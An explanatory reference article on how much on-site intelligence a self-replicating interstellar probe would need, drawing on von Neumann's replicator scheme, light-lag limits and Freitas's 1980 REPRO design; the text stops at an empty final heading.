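# How much intelligence a self-replicating interstellar probe would need

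## What is a self-replicating probe, and what counts as intelligence in one?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star and builds working copies of itself from the material it finds there. The copies then travel to other stars and do the same. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could make another machine like itself. Other people thought of the spacecraft, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever connected his machines with interstellar travel.

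In rough outline, a full cycle starts when the probe brakes from interstellar speed into an orbit around something useful. It surveys the planets, moons and asteroids for a site with the right materials and lands a seed there, the small set of machines that will grow into a factory. These machines mine rock, refine it into usable elements, make parts and assemble them into bigger machines. For a long time, most of this work goes into expanding the factory. Once the factory is large enough, it starts building probes. It tests and fuels each one, gives it a fresh seed and launches it. In the earliest worked-out engineering design, *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas 1980), the full cycle takes about a thousand years.

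The replicator is the part of the probe that does the copying, not including rockets and shielding. Fan-out is the number of new probes that each settled site sends onward. With a fan-out of two and no losses, ten rounds turn one probe into 1,024.

*More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-replicating machines, credits the British scientist J. D. Bernal with the first description of a self-reproducing spacecraft, in 1929. In the early 1960s the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed sending automated probes to contact other civilizations, though his probes did not reproduce. In 1974 the computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested a machine that builds itself out of interstellar gas and reproduces each time it has covered a fixed distance, so that a sphere of such machines spreads from the home planet without thinning out. In Chris Boyce's 1979 scenario,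 which is close to the modern one, the probe lands, copies itself from asteroids or similar material, sends off the copies and then explores. According to Darling's *von Neumann probe*, Boyce's replicator had "human-level intelligence", which here means the ability to do the mental work of a competent human across most tasks. It is not obvious that a probe would need that much intelligence.

### Copying without understanding

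One old argument against self-copying machines was that a machine must comprehend itself before it can copy itself, and a part cannot comprehend the whole. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, lists this objection next to a more technical one, that a machine carrying a complete description of itself would also have to carry a description of that description, and so on without end.

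The scheme that von Neumann (1951) set out in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* gets round both. It has four components:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description and does nothing else with it;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on and off;
- a description, I, which someone inserts into the machine at the start.

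Suppose I describes the combination A + B + C. The controller first starts the constructor, which reads the description as instructions and builds a second A + B + C with an empty slot for a description. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the description mark by mark without interpreting it. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the empty slot and releases the new machine, which is now a second (A + B + C) + I(A + B + C).

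There is no regress because the description covers only A, B and C. It doesn't need to cover itself, because the machine uses it twice, first following it as instructions and then copying it without interpreting it. Freitas and Merkle run the copier before the constructor and reach the same result. Living cells divide the labour in a similar way, with ribosomes translating genetic instructions into proteins and separate enzymes copying the DNA.

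Von Neumann's constructor is universal, meaning it can build anything in a wide class of objects, including itself, from a description. He showed that if the machine is given a description of itself plus any other device, F, it will copy itself and also build F. If an error changes the F part of the description, the offspring still reproduce but make a different by-product. A probe does not strictly need this universality. Barry McMullin, a researcher quoted by Freitas and Merkle, calls it "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to replicate.

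In an informal version of the scheme, the machine sits in a reservoir of floating loose parts, of perhaps a dozen kinds. It grabs a part and checks whether it is the next one on its instruction tape. If not, it throws the part back and grabs another. If so, it joins the part to what it has already built. When the offspring is complete, the machine copies its tape into it and switches it on. Freitas and Gilbreath write that the machine does all this "without really understanding what it is doing".

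To treat the problem rigorously, von Neumann moved to an imaginary world laid out like a chequerboard, where every square is in one of 29 states and changes by a fixed rule that depends on itself and its neighbours. According to Freitas, the machine in that world has a body of 80 by 400 squares, or 32,000 in all, and a tail of 150,000 squares of coded instructions, which is about 82% of the whole. A later design by Stevens, for an abstract environment in which parts move and connect, has almost the same proportions, with 49,152 of its 59,504 parts forming the memory. In both designs, most of the machine is storage, and a fairly small mechanism reads it.

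Following instructions is enough here mostly because the machine's surroundings make the task easy. Every part it needs is available in unlimited numbers and in working order, picking up the wrong one only wastes time, and nothing wears out. Taylor and Dorin point out in *From Idea to Reality* that the design leaves out fuel and energy and has no system of self-maintenance, so damage from outside could easily ruin it. The chequerboard machine has to assume that its building site is empty because it cannot check, and Freitas and Gilbreath add that it has no complete way of finding out if the assumption is false.

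### From a stocked room to bare rock

How hard it is for a replicator to copy itself thus depends on what its environment supplies. At one extreme, a robot in an example from the NASA study "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished twin. In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed a rough way to measure this dependence. He used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a replicator needs from outside, which might include prefabricated parts, tools and information as well as raw material and energy. As Taylor and Dorin explain his view, a replicator's autonomy depends on how complex a frame it needs.

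The frame at another star, meaning the surroundings the probe has to build from, is about as simple as possible, with only rock, ice, gas and starlight. Before a machine can pick up a bearing, other machines have to find metal, dig it out, separate it, alloy it, shape it and check that the result is round. This requires much more equipment, all of which the probe must also be able to copy. The work is also less predictable. Von Neumann's parts came in a dozen kinds, and all parts of a kind were identical, whereas ore can be rich at the surface and poor ten metres down, and a drill that lasts for years in one mineral may be blunt within a week in another. Discarding a piece of rock and trying another doesn't help if the next piece is the same.

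Freitas wrote that because the probe cannot pick up its parts "free", it must carry much more descriptive data than any replicating machine built so far. More data might make up for a poorer environment, but so might more judgement on the spot, and it is far from clear in advance how much of that judgement the data can replace.

Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicator can supply for itself. Freitas and Merkle distinguish closure of matter, of energy and of information, and they count command and control of every process as part of information closure. A factory on the Moon that operators steer from Earth therefore has only partial information closure. This arrangement is workable on the Moon but not for a starship, because of light lag, the time a message takes to travel at the speed of light. Even for the nearest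 star, the lag is more than four years each way, so any minute-by-minute steering has to come from on board.

Freitas and Merkle take self-replicating computer viruses as proof that an artificial system can have complete information closure. That seems right, but the example is weak evidence about a machine on bare rock. A virus runs inside a working computer that, like von Neumann's reservoir, provides its power and every component it uses.

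### Stored knowledge and four levels of control

On-site intelligence means the sensing, planning, diagnosis and design that the probe and its machines do at the destination. It excludes knowledge worked out before launch and stored on board. A probe might carry a manual of metallurgy that took humans centuries to learn, and still need almost no intelligence to carry out one page of it. Freitas's design physically separates stored knowledge from on-site intelligence. Read-only memory caches hold the probe's plans and the instructions for building it, while other computers run the factory and respond to emergencies.

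After von Neumann's lecture, a discussion of brains turned to how far storage can go. The biologist Paul Weiss accepted that a designer can build in a correction for each foreseen error, but doubted that anyone could foresee all the injuries and variations that a real nervous system tolerates. Von Neumann answered that almost every well-planned machine contains some organs that recognize and correct errors, "always within certain limited areas". He said that one can add a second machine to watch over the first, but that nothing then checks the second.

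The same distinction applies to a probe's tasks. Stored responses can handle problems that somebody anticipated, but for other problems the probe needs a way to work out a response when they occur. The scale below sorts particular tasks into these two groups using four levels of control. It is this reference's own scale, not an established standard.

1. Fixed instructions. The machine runs through a stored sequence, with at most a stored yes-or-no test along the way. Copying the plans into a new probe's memory is a task of this sort.
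2. Adjustment by feedback. The machine measures some quantity and corrects its own action to bring the quantity back to a target, as a thermostat does. It might hold a furnace at the right temperature while the ore going in varies.
3. Planning and fault diagnosis. The machine has a model of its equipment and surroundings, and a stock of actions that it already knows, and it uses the model to choose among them. When the output of a wire mill drops, it works out whether the motor, the die or the incoming metal is to blame, then schedules the repair around other work.
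4. Invention of new methods. None of the known actions will do. The local rock holds its aluminium in a mineral for which the library has no refining process, say, and the machine has to devise one and try it out.

The machine in the reservoir of parts works at level 1. The line between levels 3 and 4 is blurry, since a good planner can combine old steps into something that looks much like an invention. A task's level also depends on the library the probe carries. If the designers had stored a refining route for every mineral the probe could plausibly meet, the aluminium problem would drop to level 3, where the machine only has to recognize the mineral and pick the route.

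Level 4 also differs from human-level intelligence, because a machine could be inventive about ore chemistry and hopeless at nearly everything else people do.

How much intelligence a probe needs also depends on how often it has to succeed. With a fan-out of five, the number of settled sites holds steady if one probe in five founds a working site. A sender who can accept four failures in five could design only for ordinary stars and accept losing probes at unusual ones, so the specification might not have to cover some of the level 4 problems.

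### A sender that wants only paperclips

How much intelligence a probe needs depends partly on what its sender wants. Boyce's probe did scientific research and reported home, and it could also found a colony. Another probe might have far less to do. The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the example well known. Its goal is deliberately silly, to illustrate that an extremely capable AI could still pursue something of no value to anyone else.

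A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental task is something it does only to get there. The maximizer wants only paperclips, but to make them it needs metal, factories to work the metal, and more probes to reach more metal, so exploration, mining, manufacture and repair all become instrumental tasks. In von Neumann's notation, the paperclip press is F, the extra device, and could be very simple, while A, B and C are the machinery that has to deal with the rock the probe mines.

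The sender and the probe also need not be equally intelligent. An AI that sends probes may be far more intelligent than any human and may do nearly all of its thinking at home, taking as many centuries as it likes to plan and test. The probe could be much less intelligent and need not represent the goal it serves, just as a bulldozer doesn't represent the road it helps build. The open question is which of the four levels each task at the destination requires.

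## What must be decided on arrival rather than before launch or by radio?

A sender that does its thinking at home can store the results on board before launch or radio them to the probe later. The probe's own intelligence has to cover whatever neither method can deliver in time.

### How long an answer takes

A probe that asks home a question waits for twice the light lag.

| Where the probe is | Distance | Wait for an answer |
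|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 light-minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Barnard's Star | 5.9 light-years | about 12 years |
| Far side of the Milky Way | about 75,000 light-years | about 150,000 years |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | about 2.5 million light-years | about 5 million years |

On Mars, a rover that meets something odd can stop and wait for its operators. A twelve-year wait for an answer is much longer, but it is still short compared with the schedule in Freitas's 1980 design, in which the seed takes 500 years to grow into a factory and the factory takes another 500 to build each new probe. In either of those periods, the probe could send about 42 questions home, waiting for the answer to each before sending the next. From the far side of the galaxy, a single answer would take about 150,000 years, or 300 such periods.

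A probe could get advice from its parent factory as well as from home. If the probes spread in short hops, the parent may be only a few light-years away, even when the probe is on the far side of the galaxy from home. But the parent is a near-copy with the same library, so it can add little beyond its own experience unless the sender puts something more intelligent at some of the sites. Long flights remove this option. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes sending probes straight to every reachable galaxy, and the first to arrive in a galaxy would have no other probe there to consult.

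### Where no answer can ever arrive

Between distant galaxies, the wait for a reply in years is more than twice the present distance in light-years, because space expands while the signals travel. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares galaxies to marks on a rubber band that is being stretched. Gravity holds some galaxies together, including the 55 or so in the Local Group, which contains the Milky Way and Andromeda. Everything outside the group is receding, and the expansion is speeding up. A light signal that leaves Earth today can therefore never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away.

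That figure is a comoving distance, which means that it leaves out the stretching of space, so a galaxy's comoving distance stays roughly constant as it recedes. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts the limit at 16.6 billion light-years and treats it as a budget. A flight over a distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v, which is how far light could have gone in the same time. Each one-way signal between the new site and home uses up another R. If exactly n signals are possible, then

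R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years.

A question and its answer make two signals, so n = 2 and R = 16.6v/(1 + 2v). R is about 5.5 billion light-years for a probe travelling at close to the speed of light, and about 4.2 billion at half the speed of light. A probe that settles farther away than R can never get an answer from home, even if it asks on arrival. If the faster probe settles more than 8.3 billion light-years away, even its question never reaches home.

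Most of the reachable volume is far away, so these limits affect most sites. By Olson's formula, if a civilization spreads at nearly the speed of light, only 1/27 of its final volume is close enough to home to exchange one question and one answer. At half the speed of light, the share is 1/8. Olson adds that a sender that cares only about its home region gains nothing from sites that can never signal home, and would presumably stop expanding once it could reach only such sites. A paperclip maximizer that values paperclips anywhere doesn't have this reason to stop.

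But the limit matters only at very large distances. NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light-years away and just outside the Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 signals with the Milky Way, and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70. These numbers depend on dark energy, which causes the acceleration, staying constant. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) notes that the future expansion would be different if dark energy varies, and Ord mentions that some evidence already casts doubt on the standard model of cosmology.

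### Decisions that can wait

A probe that radios a question home from within the same galaxy will always get an answer eventually. The answer's usefulness depends on how long the situation stays as the probe described it and on what is lost by waiting.

The next target can easily be chosen by radio. The factory at Barnard's Star can send home a list of candidates and keep working during the 12 years it waits for a reply. Nearby stars hardly move in that time, and the new probe takes 500 years to build.

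It is less clear that the landing site must be chosen on arrival. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, the follow-up to Freitas's design, the probe itself selects a suitable rocky moon after arriving. It could instead send pictures home and wait 12 years in orbit for a reply, since the moon will look the same by then. This would add about 1% to a thousand-year cycle. On the far side of the galaxy, waiting for a reply would take 150,000 years and make the cycle about 150 times longer. A sender with no deadline might accept that delay, but the seed would have to still work after all that time in orbit.

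A probe must make some decisions before a reply from home could arrive. Freitas's probe brakes for about four years as it approaches the target system. If it reports a problem when braking starts, the reply comes more than seven years after braking has ended. At its cruising speed of 12% of the speed of light, it covers about 130 million kilometres in an hour, so it can't wait for instructions about debris in its path. *The Case for Interstellar Probes* (Freitas, 1983) lists other choices that a probe can make during its approach, such as whether to fly past, release smaller probes, refuel or stop and replicate. The sender could make most of these choices before launch, but only by writing rules for what the probe might find.

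An overheating furnace will be ruined within minutes, but a jammed drill may be no worse after the 12 years it takes to get a reply by radio. Jams still need to be dealt with locally, mainly because there are so many problems like them. A factory with a 500-year schedule could stop once and wait for instructions, but it couldn't do so regularly. One question a month comes to 6,000 over the 500 years, and if work stopped for each, the waiting alone would take about 70,000 years, during which other things would break. The factory could keep its other drills running while it waits, which helps if the jam is peculiar to one drill, but not if the rock is jamming all of them.

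### New instructions by radio

The sender can also transmit without waiting for a question. Freitas's probe takes about 51 years to reach Barnard's Star, and a message sent 45 years after launch would arrive at the same time, so the probe could start work with designs 45 years newer than itself. The gain is larger on longer or slower flights. At the same speed, the trip to the far side of the galaxy takes about 625,000 years, and the newest message available on arrival would have been sent 550,000 years after launch. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light gains little, because it arrives soon after signals sent at launch.

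In 1980 the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler, who was arguing that no other intelligent species exists in the galaxy, claimed that a von Neumann machine "cannot become obsolete" because its owners can radio it instructions for making the latest devices after it arrives (quoted in *More Recent Developments*).

This seems right about what a finished factory makes, but the probe needs a good deal of working equipment before it can use the update. Freitas listed the requirements for a different case, a proposal to radio aliens instructions for building a probe. The aliens would need the technical competence to build an unfamiliar device, the right materials and tools, and the courage to switch it on. The sender would have to transmit the probe's whole store of information as well as the building instructions. A sender's own probe is an easier recipient than an alien civilization, but most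 of these requirements still apply.

The probe first needs a receiver. A heavy probe can bring a large antenna, while a very light one would have to build it from local material. Until the antenna is built, everything the light probe does, including the first mining and refining, has to work from what was on board at launch.

The factory must also be able to make the new parts. It can't use a design for a faster chip if its tools are a hundred times too coarse to make one. The sender can include designs for better tools, and for the tools that make those, but must know what equipment the factory has now. The factory's latest status report is already years old when it reaches home, and the reply takes just as long to travel back. Alternatively, the sender can start the instructions from equipment that every factory is sure to have.

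Finally, the probe itself has to check that the message arrived intact and really came from the sender, fit the new procedure into work already under way, and go back to the old one if the new one does worse. Much of this can be routine. A level 1 system can catch most copying errors with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. But if a refinery's output drops after an update, working out whether the update or the ore is to blame takes fault diagnosis, which is level 3.

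Where these conditions hold, updates can greatly reduce how much the probes have to invent. If one site reports the unfamiliar aluminium mineral from the level 4 example, the sender can work out a refining process at home and broadcast it to every site in range. The site that reported the mineral may have failed by then, but later sites can use the process instead of inventing their own.

*More Recent Developments* also describes a scenario in which the physicist Max Tegmark takes the idea further. His probes prepare a planet and then set up a superintelligent AI, perhaps with the help of information from home. A fairly simple probe might therefore be enough at first, if it could build a computer powerful enough to run that AI. But computers are among the hardest things for such a probe to make. If it can make them, the sender could also have stored the AI's program on board, since Armstrong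 and Sandberg estimate that the program and the replicator's blueprints would need storage weighing little more than a few grams.

### A plan for every case

If data is so light, the sender could try to avoid on-site planning by listing every situation the probe might find, working out the best response to each at home, and storing the table on board. The probe would then only have to measure its surroundings and look up the response.

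Suppose, for illustration, that 20 features of a site are unknown at launch, such as its gravity, temperature and rock hardness, and that each can take one of five values. There are then 5^20, or about 10^14, possible sites. If the probe carries a 1,000-bit plan for each one, the full table takes up about 10^17 bits. A plan of that size holds about 125 characters of text, which is only enough to point to procedures stored elsewhere. At the density of DNA, which Armstrong and Sandberg put at 9.13 × 10^20 bits per gram, the table would weigh about a tenth of a milligram.

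With 40 unknown features, the count rises to 5^40, about 10^28, and the table would weigh about 10,000 tonnes, ten times the payload of Freitas's probe. With 60 features, it would weigh about as much as the dwarf planet Ceres. Denser storage hardly helps, because each extra feature makes the table five times larger. A medium a thousand times denser than DNA would make room for only four more features.

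Time is a problem as well as weight. Even the smaller table, for 20 features, would take a single computer about 3 million years to work out at one second per plan. Radioing it to the probe at a million bits per second would take another 3,000 years.

The count so far covers only the state of the site on arrival. Once work starts, a drill may break or a vein of ore may run out, and the right response often depends on what has happened before. Twenty successive events with five possible outcomes each can unfold in about 10^14 ways for each possible site.

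### Shrinking the table

The probe doesn't need to store the full table, because most features don't affect most decisions. The choice of drill bit may depend on the rock's hardness and temperature, but hardly at all on the length of the day. If the 40 features fall into ten groups of four, each group has 5^4 = 625 combinations. If each decision also depends on only one group, ten tables with 6,250 entries in total can replace the full table's 10^28. Feedback shrinks the tables further, since a furnace that adjusts its heating by measuring its own temperature doesn't need a separate plan for each outside temperature.

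Such general rules work as long as the groups are separate. T. J. Grant, who wrote about the computers and repair robots of Project Daedalus, a 1970s British design for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's Star, gave an example of how they can interfere with each other. Centauri Dreams' *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe* (2013) quotes it from his 1978 paper. A robot finds a crack in a structural member and welds a strengthening plate over it. The plate then blocks access to unreliable parts behind the member, which the robots will need to replace later. The rules for fixing cracks and replacing parts may each be sound, but the ship still needs a way to check how one repair affects the next. Grant wanted its computers to assess the likely consequences of an action beforehand and choose another access route or repair if necessary, which is planning at level 3.

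The sender can find many of these clashes before launch by simulating the factory on millions of invented sites. It can discard physically impossible combinations and see which of the rest occur often enough to deserve a plan. But the model contains only the kinds of rock and failure that somebody put into it, or that follow from those. No number of runs will reveal a mineral dust that slowly eats away the seals if nobody knew that dust could do that.

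A telescope can check some of the assumptions about the destination before launch. If it determines 10 of the 40 features, it cuts the number of cases by a factor of 5^10, or almost 10 million, and the 10,000-tonne table shrinks to about a kilogram. Even a rough survey can matter a lot. Freitas planned to mine fusion fuel from the atmosphere of a giant planet, which he expected to find because theory suggested that most single stars had at least one. Astronomers have since found four planets at Barnard's Star, all less massive than Earth, and no giant. Freitas's fallback was to take the fuel from a large comet. A probe carrying both plans would only have to find out whether the system had a giant planet and choose the plan that fits.

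But telescopes can't show what is ten metres below a moon's surface, and their images are old. An image of Barnard's Star is already 6 years out of date at launch and will be 57 years out of date when the probe arrives. A probe sent to a galaxy several billion light-years away would arrive billions of years after the light used to plan its mission left that galaxy, and no telescope now planned could pick out moons there.

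All these methods reduce the number of listed cases, but even a table with 10^28 entries doesn't cover a forty-first feature that its designers didn't think of. Grant expected such surprises even on Daedalus, a ship whose builders would know every part. In the passages that Centauri Dreams quotes, he writes that the robots may have to reach a component that has never failed before, diagnose a rare defect or devise a new repair procedure, and that "simple failures are rare". Daedalus only had to last about 50 years, while a replicator has to work for centuries on a site that nobody has visited.

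The sender can at least store a default response for situations that no plan covers, perhaps to shut down the affected machines, report home and try another moon. This takes very little data, and a sender with many probes may accept losing a few sites that way. But it only works if the probe can detect that none of its plans fits, and a machine that sorts every reading into the nearest of five values will always select a plan, even when none is suitable.

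## What does Freitas's 1980 design ask of its computers?

Freitas called his probe REPRO. He offered it as a demonstration that such a machine is plausible, "not a set of blueprints", but he estimated the mass and power consumption of nearly every kind of machine it would need, including the computers. His working shows how he reached the figure for the computers, which depends little on what they have to do.

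### The flight and the landing

REPRO is an enlarged Daedalus that needs much more fuel because it has to stop at its target instead of flying past. Freitas first doubled the Daedalus ship, to 107,000 tonnes, so that its two stages could slow a payload of 1,000 tonnes. He then added a far bigger stage underneath to bring that ship up to interstellar speed. He kept Daedalus's ratio of about 100 tonnes at launch for each tonne carried, which brings the total to 10.7 million tonnes (1.07 × 10^10 kg), about 94% of it fuel.

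The flight to Barnard's Star takes 51 years. The big stage burns for 4 years, and the ship then coasts for 43 before turning round to brake. It then enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet. Freitas assumed it would find a moon about 100 km across, with the composition of an average asteroid.

The seed, which Freitas writes as SEED, weighs 443 tonnes, a little under half the payload. It lands with the ship's surviving repair robots and most of its 412-megawatt power supply, about 500 tonnes in all. Gravity on such a moon is 0.7% of Earth's, so a small engine can bring everything down in eight hours. The seed's own computers start up on landing and work with the ship's flight computer, which stays in orbit.

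### A thousand years of growth and building

The seed spends the first 500 years of the cycle growing into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, 781 times its original mass. The factory then builds a new probe in the second 500 years. Without growing first, the seed would need 390,000 years to build the probe.

New machines help to build further machines, so the seed grows exponentially:

M(t) = M₀ e^(Xt)

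Here M₀ is the mass that lands, t is the time in years and X is the growth rate. Going from 443 tonnes to 346,000 tonnes in 500 years requires

X = ln(346,000 / 443) / 500 = 6.66 / 500 ≈ 0.0133,

or about 1.3% a year. The mass doubles roughly every 52 years. (Freitas and Merkle give 53.7 years, which is what a rate of exactly 1.3%, compounded once a year, comes to.)

The final mass of 346,000 tonnes comes from a second condition. The finished factory must build a new probe, which has a mass of 560,000 tonnes without fuel, in 500 years. A starship contains more rare elements than a factory does, and Freitas calculated that the same effort would produce 4.1 times as much factory equipment, or about 2.3 million tonnes. That is 4,600 tonnes a year, or 1.33% of the factory's mass. A much smaller or larger factory would not satisfy both conditions.

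Freitas therefore derived the growth rate from the 500-year schedule he had chosen, not from the performance of any working machine. He then checked whether enough equipment to keep to the schedule would fit into the factory. For the refineries, he started from a proposed plant for making aluminium from lunar soil and assumed a tenfold improvement. His estimates for every kind of machine add up to 283,000 tonnes, which leaves 18% of the factory's mass to spare.

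The analysis of materials closure is the most detailed part of the design, and Freitas and Merkle call it the first published worked example for a replicating system. It covers 86 device structures and 84 chemical elements. Freitas had no parts list for the factory, so he gave it the same mix of elements that American industry consumed in the mid-1970s. The resulting mass budget is fairly good evidence that a replicator of this size is possible, but it doesn't show that the machines can do the work unsupervised.

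The slow growth makes planning easier. The seed has to add only about six tonnes of machinery to itself in its first year, so the computers have plenty of time to plan each step.

### Thirteen kinds of robot

Freitas divides the equipment into 13 "species" of robot, an idea that Centauri Dreams traces to the repair robots of Daedalus. Some, such as the power plants, are robots only in a loose sense.

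| Kind | Job | Mass in the factory (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | Refine ore into elements and make about 100 basic chemicals | 59,100 |
| Aerostats | Float in the giant planet's atmosphere and collect fuel | 101,000 |
| Miners | Find and dig up ore | 2,570 |
| Metallurgists | Make alloys, plastics and crystals for electronics | 59 |
| Computers | Direct the other machines | 7,600 |
| Fabricators | Turn materials into parts | 27 |
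| Assemblers | Put the parts together | 27 |
| Warehousers | Store materials, parts and fuel | 1,040 |
| Crawlers | Haul loads across the surface | 292 |
| Tankers | Bring fuel from the planet to the moon | 71,600 |
| Wardens | Maintain, repair and rearrange equipment | 39,100 |
| Verifiers | Test samples of what the other robots produce | 391 |
| Power plants | Supply electricity | 550 |

The seed brings only the first nine kinds. It takes its wardens and its power supply from the ship, and it has to build tankers and verifiers on the moon.

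Freitas describes three of the 13 as "semi-intelligent": the miners, fabricators and assemblers. He doesn't define the word, and it seems to cover quite different abilities. The miners drill, blast and shovel, and look for surface veins and local pockets of rich ore, though survey satellites do most of the prospecting. The fabricators and assemblers need more intelligence. Freitas supposed that a semi-intelligent robot weighing one tonne could replace one person in heavy industry, who produces 50 tonnes a year. At this rate, about 22 fabricators and 22 assemblers can do all the heavy work on a starship in 500 years, and another five or so of each can do the electronics.

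The figure of 50 tonnes a year depends on human skill. A worker on a production line notices that a plate is warped or that a tool has begun to chatter, often without being told to look for it. Freitas assumed that a robot would produce as much as the worker, but he didn't explain how it would notice such problems. It might not need to if the line were designed well enough, but he doesn't discuss this.

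### What the central computers have to do

The central computers make most of the larger decisions. Freitas gives them the following work:

- steering the ship to another star, choosing a suitable moon by remote sensing and entering orbit around it;
- running a network of satellites that map the moon, look for ore deposits and estimate the reserves;
- putting up the factory "virtually from scratch" over 500 years, then operating it for at least 500 more;
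- coordinating production, schedules, repairs and inspections;
- exploring the rest of the system and sending reports home;
- responding to emergencies and unexpected events.

Freitas doesn't break these duties into steps, but most of them can be placed on the four-level scale. Sending a routine report is level 1 and holding an orbit is level 2. Choosing the moon is level 3, because the computer would have to measure the candidates and weigh them against each other. The sender could store the criteria before launch, since Freitas himself applied only a few, mainly the moon's size, its composition and how far out it orbits. Scheduling the factory is also level 3.

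Only the last duty is open-ended. A clogged refinery is a level 3 problem if the library has a procedure for clearing it. Some unexpected events could have no procedure, and Freitas gives no examples that would help judge how common those are.

Freitas included verifiers partly to guard against errors and mismanagement by the computers themselves. Verifiers help more with detecting problems than with diagnosing them. A verifier can find that a batch of metal is impure, but the computers still have to work out why, and their own errors may be the cause.

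### A size borrowed from Daedalus

Freitas calculated the mass of the computers without using this list of duties. Daedalus has 10 tonnes of computers for a payload of 450 tonnes, and they draw 1 kilowatt. That makes 0.022 kg of computer for each kilogram it looks after, and 0.1 watts for each kilogram of computer. Freitas judged that REPRO's computers must be "at least an order of magnitude more complicated". He also assumed that technology would improve by an order of magnitude. The two factors cancel, so he could apply Daedalus's ratios unchanged:

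0.022 × 3.46 × 10^8 kg ≈ 7.6 × 10^6 kg of computers

7.6 × 10^6 kg × 0.1 W/kg ≈ 760 kilowatts

The computers therefore make up about 2% of the factory's mass and use less than 0.02% of its power. The web version of the paper, which comes from an earlier draft than the published article, lists their mass as 7.61 × 10^7 kg. This must be a misprint, because the ratio and the power figure in the same row of the table both give a tenth of that, and the factory subtotal adds up only with the smaller number.

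Estimating computers by mass gives odd results. A warehouse full of identical crates would get the same 7,600 tonnes of computers as the factory if the two weighed the same. The method also gives the newly landed seed less than 10 tonnes, not counting its memory stores, although the seed arguably has the harder job. It has to open the first mine and start every process on unfamiliar ground, while the mature factory mostly repeats those processes on a larger scale. If 10 tonnes of computers can manage the first few decades, most of the 7,600 tonnes must be for handling many machines at once rather than solving harder problems.

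The starting point is at least as uncertain as the scaling, because Freitas scaled up the weight of the Daedalus computers, and nobody knew how to write their software. *The Daedalus Future* (Baxter, 2013) reviews the AI that the mission would need and the society that the Daedalus team expected to build the ship, probably late in the 21st century. Grant wanted the ship's computers to be "captain and crew of the starship" and capable of "adaptive learning and flexible goal seeking", but he could only sketch the AI that would do this. He speculated that the computers would write most of their own software before launch, starting from a general design by a human team.

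### If the computers had to be bigger

The factory has 63,000 tonnes to spare, enough room for about nine times the planned mass of computers, so the estimate could be far too low without exceeding the mass budget. Making the computers is harder than finding room for them. By Freitas's figures, a one-tonne robot makes electronics about 1,600 times more slowly than heavy parts. To make the factory's computers at a steady rate throughout the first 500 years, the seed would have to land with 709 tonnes of electronics fabricators and another 709 tonnes of assemblers, but the whole seed weighs only 443 tonnes.

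Freitas got round this by having half of that equipment spend 267 years making more of its own kind before switching to electronics, while the other half makes computers from the start. Even so, fabricators and assemblers take up 165 tonnes of the seed, although one tonne of each would be enough for everything except electronics. More than a third of the seed's mass is therefore there to make computers that will amount to 2% of the factory.

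If the factory needed ten times as many computers, the equipment could make them after multiplying for roughly another 180 years. Waiting wouldn't improve the program, though. If the program can't work out why a refinery keeps failing, running it on ten times as many computers may only produce a wrong answer faster.

### Six copies of the plans

Freitas estimated the memory separately. He took 10^4 bits per kilogram as the typical information content of cars, spacecraft and other machines, and multiplied it by the mass of the factory plus an unfueled probe, 9.06 × 10^8 kg. The result is about 9 × 10^12 bits, or a little over a terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard drive today, but at the storage density Freitas assumed, the memory would weigh 9 tonnes.

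The seed carries six such stores, or caches. Three stay near the factory, where the computers can compare them to catch errors. Crawlers take the other three to the far side of the moon and bury them, so that one disaster can't destroy all six. Together the six weigh 54 tonnes, more than five times as much as the seed's working computers.

Estimating the number of bits from mass is about as crude as sizing the computers from mass. The estimate includes a separate description of each of the factory's 7,700 wardens, though one would do for all of them. It includes nothing for knowledge that isn't part of any machine, such as how to recognize an ore or what to try when a seal leaks. Removing the duplicate descriptions would leave room for that knowledge. Aerostats, tankers and wardens make up about 212,000 tonnes of the factory, and describing each kind only once would free about 2 × 10^12 bits.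 That is enough for 2 billion plans of 1,000 bits each, which would cover every combination of 13 unknown features, or many more features if they fall into separate groups.

### Was it "basic AI"?

Armstrong and Sandberg used REPRO in 2013 to set an upper limit on the weight of a replicator, and wrote that it "required basic AI". This is hard to reconcile with Freitas's view that even the Daedalus computers must be capable of "lateral thinking and intuition", and that REPRO's must be at least ten times more complicated. Lateral thinking comes close to the definition of level 4.

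The difference may be partly because Armstrong and Sandberg wanted a weight, not an account of the control system. They also mention AI as an exception to assumptions that they otherwise call "extraordinarily conservative", so they regarded it as something Freitas had taken for granted. And "basic" may be relative, since a factory controller could look basic next to the other technology they discuss. They assume that humans will have AI of some kind within a few millennia, and mention in passing how little storage a copy of a human brain might need.

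But they give no reason for the word, and the rest of their summary is imprecise too. They put the replication time at 500 years, half of Freitas's cycle, and describe all stages of the replication as "detailed", although Freitas detailed only the materials and not the control system. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, point out that he gave no details of the AI his probe would need.

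"Basic" could still be more accurate than Freitas's own description, at least if it means level 3. He took the requirement for lateral thinking from Daedalus without naming a job on REPRO that needs it, and apart from handling unexpected events, none of the duties he lists clearly requires more than planning and diagnosis. Neither description is based on an analysis of the tasks, so neither is strong evidence of how much intelligence the probe needs.

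### When the moon doesn't match the design

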